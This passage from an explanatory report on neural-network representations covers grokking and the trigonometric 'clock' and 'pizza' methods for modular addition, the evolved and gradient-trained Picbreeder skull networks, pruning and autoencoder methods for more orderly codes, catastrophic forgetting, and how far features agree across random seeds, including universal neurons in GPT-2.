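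The newborns who matched syllables to shapes may have had a symbol-like code for number, but the untrained networks worked only with pictures of dots, and their number units were sensitive to how those dots looked. A network can have many more selective units and still be sensitive to the dots' appearance. Zhang and Wu trained a network to name the number of dots, and 68.4% of the units in its last convolutional layer became number-selective. About 60% still passed with 100 pictures per combination, so these units were far more robust than those in the object-recognition network. The network was 95.6% accurate on new pictures of the kind it had trained on, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the dots varied 50% more in size, with most of the errors on larger numbers.

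## A network that learns modular addition

The number units in the last section were sensitive to how the dots looked. In modular addition, the network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the numbers have no appearance. Small networks trained from random weights have learned a general method for this task, and researchers understand it well enough to write it as a formula.

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Researchers usually choose a prime p. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, so the full addition table has p² entries, and researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts two ways of fitting the training entries. A network can store each answer separately, which doesn't help with the missing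 entries, or it can represent the circular order of the numbers and reuse it for every pair, including pairs it wasn't trained on.

### A late jump to correct answers

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for addition, division and other operations. Their best-known network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It answered the training entries almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but barely generalised before step 100,000. It took nearly a million steps to answer the other half almost perfectly. The researchers called this delayed generalisation grokking.

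Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, accuracy on training and test entries rose together. The network failed to generalise on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it memorised its training entries but did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of inputs. Its embeddings place every number on several circles, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, the number x lies at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/113, so its coordinates are cos(wx) and sin(wx).

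The attention heads and the hidden layer then add the angles of a and b using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output layer compares the result with every possible answer c and adds up the scores from all the circles:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1.

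With p = 7, one step round the circle of frequency 1 is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) lies at 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1, the right answer. The scores for 1 and for the wrong answer 2 are:

| Frequency | Score for c = 1 | Score for c = 2 |
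|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 |

A single frequency ranks the right answer first, but using several makes its lead much larger. The extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990.

### Removing the frequencies

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. To test whether the network uses these cosines, the researchers removed components from the output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much higher, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

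They made a similar change in the hidden layer. The formula predicts that only ten directions matter there, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

By the tests used in this report, the code is sensible and the network uses it. It is also largely symbol-like, because the code for a sum is nearly the same whichever pair of numbers produced it. But the network has to learn each number's place on the circles separately. When it trains on 30% of the addition table, it sees each number about 34 times in each position, so the test uses new pairs of familiar numbers. A number left out of training would have no learned place on any circle, so Marcus's argument about training space still applies.

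### What happens before the jump

Nanda and colleagues used the formula to track how the method developed, using two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before accuracy does. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five final frequencies are kept in the output. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network starts to depend on them.

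For the first 1,400 passes through the data, training loss and excluded loss both fell, which suggests that the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but accuracy on new pairs stayed poor. The circular method was already forming, but the memorised answers still interfered with it. Test loss dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost the memorised solution.

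The researchers attribute both later changes to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of answers takes larger weights than the circular method, so weight decay favours the circular method once it works. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also led to grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

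Networks can generalise without weight decay, as Power and colleagues' million-step network did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that bursts of instability during training without it may have a similar effect. Weight decay can still greatly reduce the data networks need. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other changes to training.

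The strength of the decay must also suit the amount of data. At the standard strength, networks adding modulo 53 never generalised, perhaps because their small table was easy to memorise. They did generalise when the decay was five times as strong. Networks adding modulo 401 generalised immediately from 30% of their much larger table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a theory by Vikrant Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a general one compete under weight decay. The theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising after further training on too little data, so the general solution is stable only under suitable training conditions.

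### Different seeds, different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained the same transformer from five random starts. All five networks learned the trigonometric method, but with different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

All five finished memorising after about 1,400 passes, but they generalised at different times.

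Much of the variation in frequencies comes from a symmetry of the task. Doubling every number modulo 113 leaves the addition table correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A network that receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols has no information to distinguish the two tables. But a circle with frequency 28 for the original numbers has frequency 14 for the doubled ones. So no single frequency is better than another, and which ones a network learns depends on its random starting weights and the choice of training pairs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer network with cosine-shaped weights can add correctly with any non-zero frequencies, provided it has enough hidden units. The symmetry does not explain why one network uses three frequencies and another five.

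Some networks use every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each of 512 hidden units settled on one frequency, and together they covered all 11 available modulo 23. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a nearly even spread of frequencies in a similar network with 1,024 hidden units. The set of frequencies can therefore be stable across seeds if the network is wide and simple enough.

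Wave-shaped weights do not depend on ordinary gradient descent either, since *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) found them after a different training procedure. The task and the form of the network together seem to account for much of this structure.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also use the circles in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was fixed, both trained to add modulo 59. The ordinary transformer added angles as described above, a method called the clock. This requires multiplication, which attention can do. The other network averaged the two points and used the direction of their midpoint, which requires only absolute values. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle, like toppings on a pizza.

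At a single frequency, the pizza's score is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are on the circle, because the midpoint of two distant points lies near the centre, where its direction is hard to determine. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At frequency 1, the clock gives this answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the pizza gives 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The pizza's code for the answer depends partly on which numbers produced it, so it is less symbol-like than the clock's. Other frequencies compensate for the weak cases, and at frequency 2 the pizza's score for 2 + 6 is 0.90.

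In the trained pizza network, keeping only one circle reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and keeping three gave 91.4%, whereas the clock network reached 100% with three. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock above a threshold strength, which was higher in wider networks. Which method a network learns thus depends heavily on its architecture, which Elman would count as innate.

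Networks with the same design can consistently learn the same method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with several learning rules, using five seeds for each. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little a network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, and found 0.85 for a clock and 0.17 for a pizza. The values for the new networks were all between 0.976 and 0.990, much closer to the clock's. The paper also shows that a good fit is weak evidence for one method over the other, since the clock's formulas explained 81% of the variance in an artificial pizza.

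Many networks seem to be neither clocks nor pizzas. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, Zhong and colleagues classified only 34% as having circular embeddings. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain. Their criterion was strict, so a network could use trigonometry and still fail it by mixing two frequencies in one component of its embedding. Even so, fully understanding one clock network does not explain how every network solves the task.

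### Is there one algorithm behind the variants?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested whether networks learn related solutions to related tasks. They used groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements. The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

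They proposed that networks assign a matrix to each element, multiply the matrices for the two inputs, and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the trigonometric one. In a network trained on rearrangements, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Using only those two families lowered the loss by 70%.

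Networks varied in which families they used and the order in which they learned them, depending on the seed and the design. Chughtai and colleagues therefore reject "strong universality", the idea that similar training always produces the same features and circuits. They favour "weak universality", the idea that networks share a principle but implement it differently.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work disputed this account. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found that the networks sort elements into subsets called cosets instead of multiplying matrices. If that is correct, even a formula that passes removal tests can misdescribe the steps a network takes.

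McCracken and colleagues propose a different common principle, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers meet each condition, but only 10 meets both. In their account, hidden units narrow down the answer in a similar but approximate way. Each unit is active when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on that unit's circle, and groups from different circles overlap at the right answer. On this view, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

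Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with p. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random modulo 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer leads every other by more than 0.4. That number of frequencies is in line with the three to five that Nanda and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the activity of hidden units with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, and the networks kept most of their accuracy. Networks that had used every frequency used far fewer when given a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, though the researchers do not know why.

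McCracken and colleagues' unification of the clock and pizza methods is partly a matter of definition. Once a unit's response is wave-shaped, their theorem guarantees that it is active on a group of nearby numbers, so the experiments mainly confirm that the responses are wave-shaped. Unlike the clock method, the pizza method still scores 2 + 6 and 4 + 4 differently at a given frequency. The two methods can therefore be one algorithm at the level McCracken and colleagues describe and two when compared step by step. The waves recur from run to run, but their frequencies, when the network generalises and how the inputs combine can all change.

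### Beyond a closed table

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the circular method as a principle the network has learned. That description is fair, because the network fills in the missing 70% of the table. Nobody built circles into the starting weights or labeled the symbols as numbers. The case is a clear example of error correction producing an orderly code from random weights.

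Every training answer was correct, every number appeared in training, and one short rule covered the whole table, yet the main network needed roughly 10,000 passes through about 3,800 sums before it generalised. Language has irregular verbs and idioms that a speaker must store individually, so a pressure towards small weights need not replace memory with a single rule there. The same object can produce endless different patterns of pixels in photographs. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual training setup.

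Researchers could also recognise the waves because the mathematics of modular addition was already well known. No comparable formula exists for recognising a dog. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and their progress measures are specific to small networks on this task.

A language model can use similar waves in a different algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, weekdays and months. The model reuses neurons from ordinary base-10 addition. Their activity rises and falls periodically with the full sum, before it is wrapped round. A network trained only on months might instead arrange them on a circle of 12. Llama's method for months therefore depends on the other arithmetic it has learned, which cannot happen in a network trained on one addition table.

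## One image of a skull, evolved and trained

Gradient descent gave the modular-addition networks an orderly code, with help from weight decay. Without that kind of help, a network can give the right outputs from a disorderly code. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to a website bred one over many generations, and the other learned the picture by gradient descent from random weights. The researchers found that only the bred network represents the skull as symmetrical.

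### A network that turns position into colour

Both networks are compositional pattern-producing networks, or CPPNs. A CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture. Each CPPN can draw only one picture, which shows the network's behaviour for every possible input.

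Researchers can display a hidden neuron in the same way, by plotting its activity at every pixel. The resulting small pictures, one per neuron, show how the network builds up its output layer by layer. Nobody could do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

Neurons in a CPPN can have different activation functions, which convert a neuron's total input into its activity. One option is a sine wave, which makes patterns repeat. Another is a bell-shaped function:

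g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1.

Squaring removes the minus sign, so g(0.5) and g(−0.5) are both about 0.56. If all the later neurons receive x only through g, a single neuron near the start, the whole picture must be symmetrical.

### Breeding pictures

The bred skull comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each generated by a neural network, and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next 15 by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. The first networks were very small. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and others could breed from them.

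Picbreeder had no target picture, and visitors often changed their plans when something unexpected appeared. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps of its lineage, long before any of them looked like a skull. A face-like image with eyes and a mouth also appeared before the skull.

### The same skull from random weights

Evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, with a weight of zero wherever the evolved network had no connection. Extra neurons carry signals unchanged through the layers that the original connections skipped. They then replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull's colours. They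 call the method SGD, although each step used all the pixels instead of a random sample.

The hidden neurons of the evolved network show only 24 distinct activity patterns. Symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons represent the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, most of them patchy and full of fine detail unrelated to a skull, and the two sides of the picture do not match until the output layer.

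Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation (FER). It is fractured because it encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with unrelated features. Their ideal is the opposite, a unified factored representation (UFR), which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

A V-shaped graph, y = |x|, illustrates fracture. A ReLU neuron passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, so two ReLU neurons can draw the V in either of these ways:

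- **Fractured:** y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), with a = b = 1
- **Unified:** y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1

The outputs are identical. But raising a to 1.2 steepens only the right arm, while raising k to 1.2 steepens both, because the unified network stores the slope once and uses it on both sides.

The researchers made similar changes to the skull networks using weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight over a range and redrew the picture each time. One weight in the evolved network opens the skull's mouth, and another closes one eye. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to its parts. The researchers selected the published examples to show both networks at their best, but they also released the complete set.

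Two other Picbreeder images, a butterfly and an apple, gave similar results. Changing a single weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the fruit's size also changes its stem.

By this report's tests, the evolved code is sensible, and the sweeps show that the network uses it. The code is symbol-like to a limited extent, because the same information is used for both sides of the face. It is also stable in one sense, because small changes to its weights produce orderly variations. The trained code is not stable in this sense, even though its picture is just as good.

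### Looking for order in the trained network

The disorder could have come from the unusual mix of activation functions. To check, Kumar and colleagues trained networks with only ReLU neurons. The hidden neurons in these networks showed recognisable skull shapes, but with erratic fine patterns on top that cancelled out by the output.

The trained network could also have an orderly code that appears only in combinations of many neurons' activity, as in the modular-addition networks. To check, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations along which a layer's activity varies most, and plotted those instead of single neurons. The plots were slightly more organised but still far less organised than the evolved network's. The researchers also changed groups of weights together in random directions. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful, symmetrical ways,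 while the trained one became distorted.

These controls make it unlikely that the trained network is orderly throughout, but they are weaker evidence that it has no orderly directions at all. A random direction mixes many features, and in the evolved network nearly every feature is symmetrical, so most mixtures are too. If the trained network had only a few orderly directions, random changes would almost always miss them. Fitting an equation to the trained network's activity, as McCoy and colleagues did with language models, might reveal more structure.

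### What visitors selected

Picbreeder's visitors selected for networks whose pictures stayed coherent when the weights changed, which is the property weight sweeps test. The 15 pictures on the screen came mostly from copies of a parent network with slightly altered weights. If such changes usually ruined the picture, the visitor had little reason to continue. A network was more likely to leave descendants if random changes to its weights produced new expressions or shapes. The evolved skull's ancestors therefore went through something like a weight sweep in every generation, whereas the trained network only had to match the target colours.

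Kumar and colleagues largely accept this explanation. They argue that people like regular patterns and choose networks that can lead to further interesting pictures. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without visitors. Those networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. Size is only indirect evidence of fracture, but the result suggests that the open-ended search mattered rather than evolution itself.

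The wiring evolved along with the weights, but it does not guarantee an orderly code or even a correct picture. When the researchers trained the original irregular network from random weights, it got stuck in all three attempts before it could draw the skull. The layered version learned easily, but its extra connections also gave it more ways to draw the skull without using symmetry.

The experiment therefore shows that gradient descent can reach a perfect output without finding an obvious regularity in it, but not that it would miss the regularity if training rewarded finding it. The network was trained on every pixel of the skull, so there were no unseen pixels on which a patchwork could fail. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to "conventional SGD", meaning a fixed architecture trained towards a single objective, and say that other ways of using gradient descent might produce less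 fracture.

### From the skull to language models

Kumar and colleagues argue that large language models may have the same problem. In their analogy, the complete skull stands for everything a language model can do, and each pixel is one possible input. A model could answer every question on a test correctly and still have separate, clumsy mechanisms for what should be one skill. They expect this to cause the most trouble where training data are scarce, such as at the frontiers of research.

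Much of their own evidence for this step is anecdotal. GPT-3, an early language model, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but three times gave ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4o could replace selected numbers in a list but made mistakes replacing selected words in a sentence. Its image generator could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's.

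These failures could come from fractured representations, but they have other explanations. A model might have one procedure for adding a thumb and still draw ape hands badly because it has learned from fewer pictures of them. Replacing one word in a sentence also creates pressure to change others. For example, if "I" becomes "you", then "am" should become "are". Kumar and colleagues count that pressure as entanglement, but a person might find it distracting too.

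GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with farm animals. The researchers say that it might have unified its methods of addition or just learned enough separate ones. If mistakes suggest that a model's representations are fractured but correct answers are not evidence against it, behaviour alone cannot show whether they are, as the skull comparison demonstrates.

Studies of networks' internal workings provide better support. Kumar and colleagues cite a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which tracked the state of the board using many narrow rules about particular squares. They also cite research that found language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. But GPT-OSS stores words and their roles in reusable parts, at least outside arithmetic. Large models can evidently contain both kinds of representation, so we can't infer from the skull how common fracture is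 in them.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning might be one cause. Symmetry came before the skull in Picbreeder, and children learn arithmetic before calculus. A language model encounters arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it might develop a separate kind of arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use. This is plausible, but the skull experiment did not vary the order of learning alone.

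### Gradient descent with fewer connections

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradient descent can find a more orderly code if the architecture is right. They first kept the evolved network's weights of exactly 0 (a missing connection) and exactly 1 (a signal passed on unchanged). They drew the other weights at random and trained them. With suitable settings, many hidden neurons became symmetrical, though the code was less orderly than the evolved one.

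They then looked for a suitable architecture without copying the evolved wiring. Their method starts with a fully connected network that already draws the picture and removes neurons whose activity is similar to that of others in the same layer. The similarity of neurons k and j is

S = (fₖ · fⱼ) / (‖fₖ‖ × ‖fⱼ‖),

where fₖ and fⱼ list the two neurons' activity at every pixel. If the lists for three pixels were (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1), their dot product would be 8 and each would have length 3, so S would be 8/9, or about 0.89. The method pairs each neuron with its closest match. If S exceeds a threshold, it removes one of the two at random. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer, so with 20 neurons it is only 0.05, and even slightly similar neurons can count as redundant. The remaining network trains further before the next round.

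In one example, pruning reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clear left-right symmetry. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this structure when they left about the same number of weights. The structure therefore depends on which connections remain as well as how many.

To compare networks, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight in turn, usually by 0.5 for the Picbreeder images, and asked a vision-language model to judge the new picture. The score is the share of weights that pass. The scores appear to correspond to the methods as follows:

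| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-based pruning with Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning with Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| The same, with a more exact version of Muon | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved original | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

Even the best of the trained networks reached only 29% to 42% of the evolved networks' scores. Networks trained with the better optimisers also matched the target picture more closely, which Do and colleagues think explains their higher scores.

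It is unclear what these scores measure. In the main text, a weight counts as a success if the changed picture still shows the same object. But under the printed instructions, the judge decides whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way, such as a change of identity. A weight that turns the skull into something else would fail by the first definition and pass by the second, while a weight with no effect would do the reverse. The pictures of the hidden neurons are therefore safer evidence of improvement than the scores.

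Depth also matters. The pruned skull network had an orderly code with 12 layers, but not with 11 or 13. The best depth differs between images, and Do and colleagues found that it tends to be greater for images that are harder to compress. They use this relationship to predict a suitable depth, give or take six layers. Since one layer can make the difference, anyone using the prediction still has to try many depths.

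They offer a mathematical explanation based on counting solutions. Suppose a picture needs P basic parts and a network has L layers of W neurons. Among all the weight settings that draw the picture, the share ρ that use the parts in an orderly way is at most about

ρ ≤ W! / ((W − P)! × W^(PL)).

Adding neurons or layers shrinks this share, because a larger network has many more disorderly ways to draw the same picture. For three parts, the predicted best size is two layers of six neurons, where the formula gives 120/46,656, or about 0.26%. But Do and colleagues also argue that nearly all solutions at the best size are orderly, which would require a share close to 100%. The formula may help explain why larger networks become disorderly, but not why gradient descent succeeds at the best size.

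The method also produced symmetrical features for images from outside Picbreeder, including a car and a cat. It worked only partly for a scene with a cube and a sphere, and less well for a photograph of a butterfly against a natural background. When one network had to draw the skull, the butterfly or the apple depending on an extra input, the orderly code disappeared.

That failure matters for the comparison with language models, which must learn a huge number of different things. But three unrelated pictures are not the best test of whether more data helps. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two, four, eight or even trillions of different skulls. All the skulls would be symmetric, so learning symmetry once might be easier than learning each skull separately.

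### Teaching a network a new expression

A network with orderly representations should be easier to change without damaging what it has already learned. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the skull paper, tested this prediction in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Pascanu and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting depends on the optimiser, but Lehman and Stanley kept the training method the same and compared different representations.

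Their simplest test uses the V-shaped graph. One network has a hand-built unified code, and others learn the graph from random weights. The researchers then train each network only on positive values of x, first towards a V with a different slope and then back to the original. After many cycles, they measure the error for negative x, which the new training never included. In a similar test for the skull, they train the network on part of the image and check whether the rest stays intact.

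Forgetting occurs because many weight settings fit the right half of the graph equally well but produce different left halves, and training on the right half does not favor settings that preserve the left. In the unified network, both halves depend on the same slope, so returning the right half to its original slope also restores the left.

However, a fractured network does not necessarily forget. In the two-neuron example above, ReLU(−x) is zero whenever x is positive, so training on the right half never changes b, and the left arm stays as it was. Forgetting comes from entanglement, when neurons affect both halves in unrelated ways. It is therefore a better test of whether a code keeps things separate than of whether it stores each regularity once.

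Lehman and Stanley report that the factored networks forgot substantially less in both the graph and picture experiments, as long as the new task fitted their structure. They expect this advantage to disappear when it does not, such as when a symmetrical network has to learn asymmetrical data. Even a suitable task can break the code if the change is too large, as when a new slope far from the old one destroys the symmetry of the V.

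The result is less general than it sounds because the task has to fit the code. The picture experiments use a variation, such as opening the skull's mouth, that the evolved network can produce by changing one weight. It is not surprising that this network can learn and reverse the change more easily than one with no such weight. In a more demanding test, researchers would choose the new tasks before anyone had examined either network.

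In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley trained new networks to copy the internal representations of factored ones, and these networks also forgot less. This helps separate the effect of the code from that of the evolved network's history. Gradient descent can therefore learn a more stable code if a good one already exists for it to copy.

### Rewarding regular features

*Are UFOs Real?* by Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) describes a way to encourage an orderly code without an example to copy. Lehman and Stanley are also among its authors. The method adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input is the hidden activity of the main network. In simplified form, the main network minimises

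total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the importance of the second term. A hidden pattern with the same left and right sides is easier to compress than a patchwork, so the main network has a reason to use it. The task error stops the network from making all its activity identical, which would be very easy to compress but useless for drawing.

Sheppard and colleagues call this autoencoder a unified factored organizer. When they trained a network to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, its hidden neurons were visibly more regular with the autoencoder than without it. The training did not rely on visitors selecting ancestors, as the butterfly's evolution did.

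They also tested the method on division modulo 97, the task on which Power and colleagues' best-known network grokked. With weight decay, the autoencoder cut the number of steps a transformer needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems by a factor of about 12, based on the median runs from eight random starts. Without weight decay, it cut the number by a factor of more than 100. These figures don't include the computation needed to train the autoencoder.

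The division result shows that the method helps networks generalise sooner, at least on a task with a simple hidden structure. It is less direct evidence of a factored code, since weight decay also speeds up grokking and the skull paper distinguishes factoring from compression. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of a skull might leave out a separate control for the mouth or an eye, because a single still picture never shows them moving. A reward for compression might therefore produce symmetry without those controls. Weight sweeps could test whether the controls are present.

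### Picbreeder without people

In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with the same breeding procedure, but vision-language models chose the pictures instead of visitors. Akarsh Kumar, the lead author of the skull paper, also took part in this study. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared collection, and each published a picture after 20 generations.

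The agents produced recognisable objects, but the researchers judged the human collection more varied and evocative. People also made larger jumps between published pictures. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The agents reached a car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

Earle and colleagues measured how widely the pictures were spread in a space of visual features. Pictures chosen by the agents with the standard settings scored 0.614 and pictures chosen at random scored 0.612, so much of the visual variety may come from the networks and their random mutations rather than from the agents' judgement. Giving the agents 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665 but also led to more pictures that were noisy and nondescript.

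This experiment could help explain why the evolved skull has such an orderly representation. If the agents' networks are equally orderly, human taste isn't needed to produce that order. If they are not, human choices probably contributed more than NEAT's gradual growth from small networks. But Earle and colleagues aimed to reproduce Picbreeder's conditions, not necessarily the quality of its representations, and they compared finished pictures rather than hidden neurons.

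## Whether retraining from new random weights gives the same features

The evolved and trained skull networks drew the same picture with very different hidden neurons, but they had also been produced in very different ways. To find out how much depends on chance, researchers train the same design several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. Small networks trained this way on modular addition learned different frequencies.

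Larger networks trained from different random weights could agree or differ in their individual neurons, their geometry, or their interpretable features. Two networks have the same geometry when the same inputs lie close together in a layer's activity. Interpretable features are patterns across many neurons that stand for something a person can name, such as legal language.

### Ten runs of each language model

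In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine training runs to an existing one for each of five small language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run's random seed set both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text, so differences between the runs do not come from the starting weights alone. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in training error.

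The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled near 0.5. With four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer on 62.5% of questions, compared with 25% by chance. These small models get many questions wrong, so some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing.

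The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the networks' activity. The scores were similar across seeds, and they concluded that the representations were similar too. But each network had its own classifiers, so the scores show only that the networks contain similar amounts of information, which they might store differently.

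Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten runs by the probabilities they gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σₛ p(s) log(p(s) / p′(s)),

which is zero if two networks give every token s the same probability. At first the networks were alike because they all treated every token as almost equally likely. Between steps 16 and 256 they became even more alike, as they learned how common each token is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 while learning to use context, although each was getting better at prediction.

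After that, the larger networks slowly converged again, but the smallest ones ended about as far apart as they had begun. Networks differed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start. They were more alike on function words, such as "the", than on nouns and verbs. One of the five seeds was an outlier at the largest size, which may have made the largest networks look less alike than they usually are.

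### Neurons with a counterpart

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for individual neurons that recur across training runs. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other copies. A search through tens of thousands of neurons will always turn up some correlation, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of the other copy's neurons and subtracted the result. If a neuron's best matches averaged 0.85 and the best mixtures averaged 0.25, its excess correlation would be 0.60.

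Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say there is no principled threshold. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights.

Universal neurons usually have a clear meaning. For example, one is active just after a comma and another in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% of them remain universal in later stages. The network uses these neurons, since removing them makes its predictions considerably worse.

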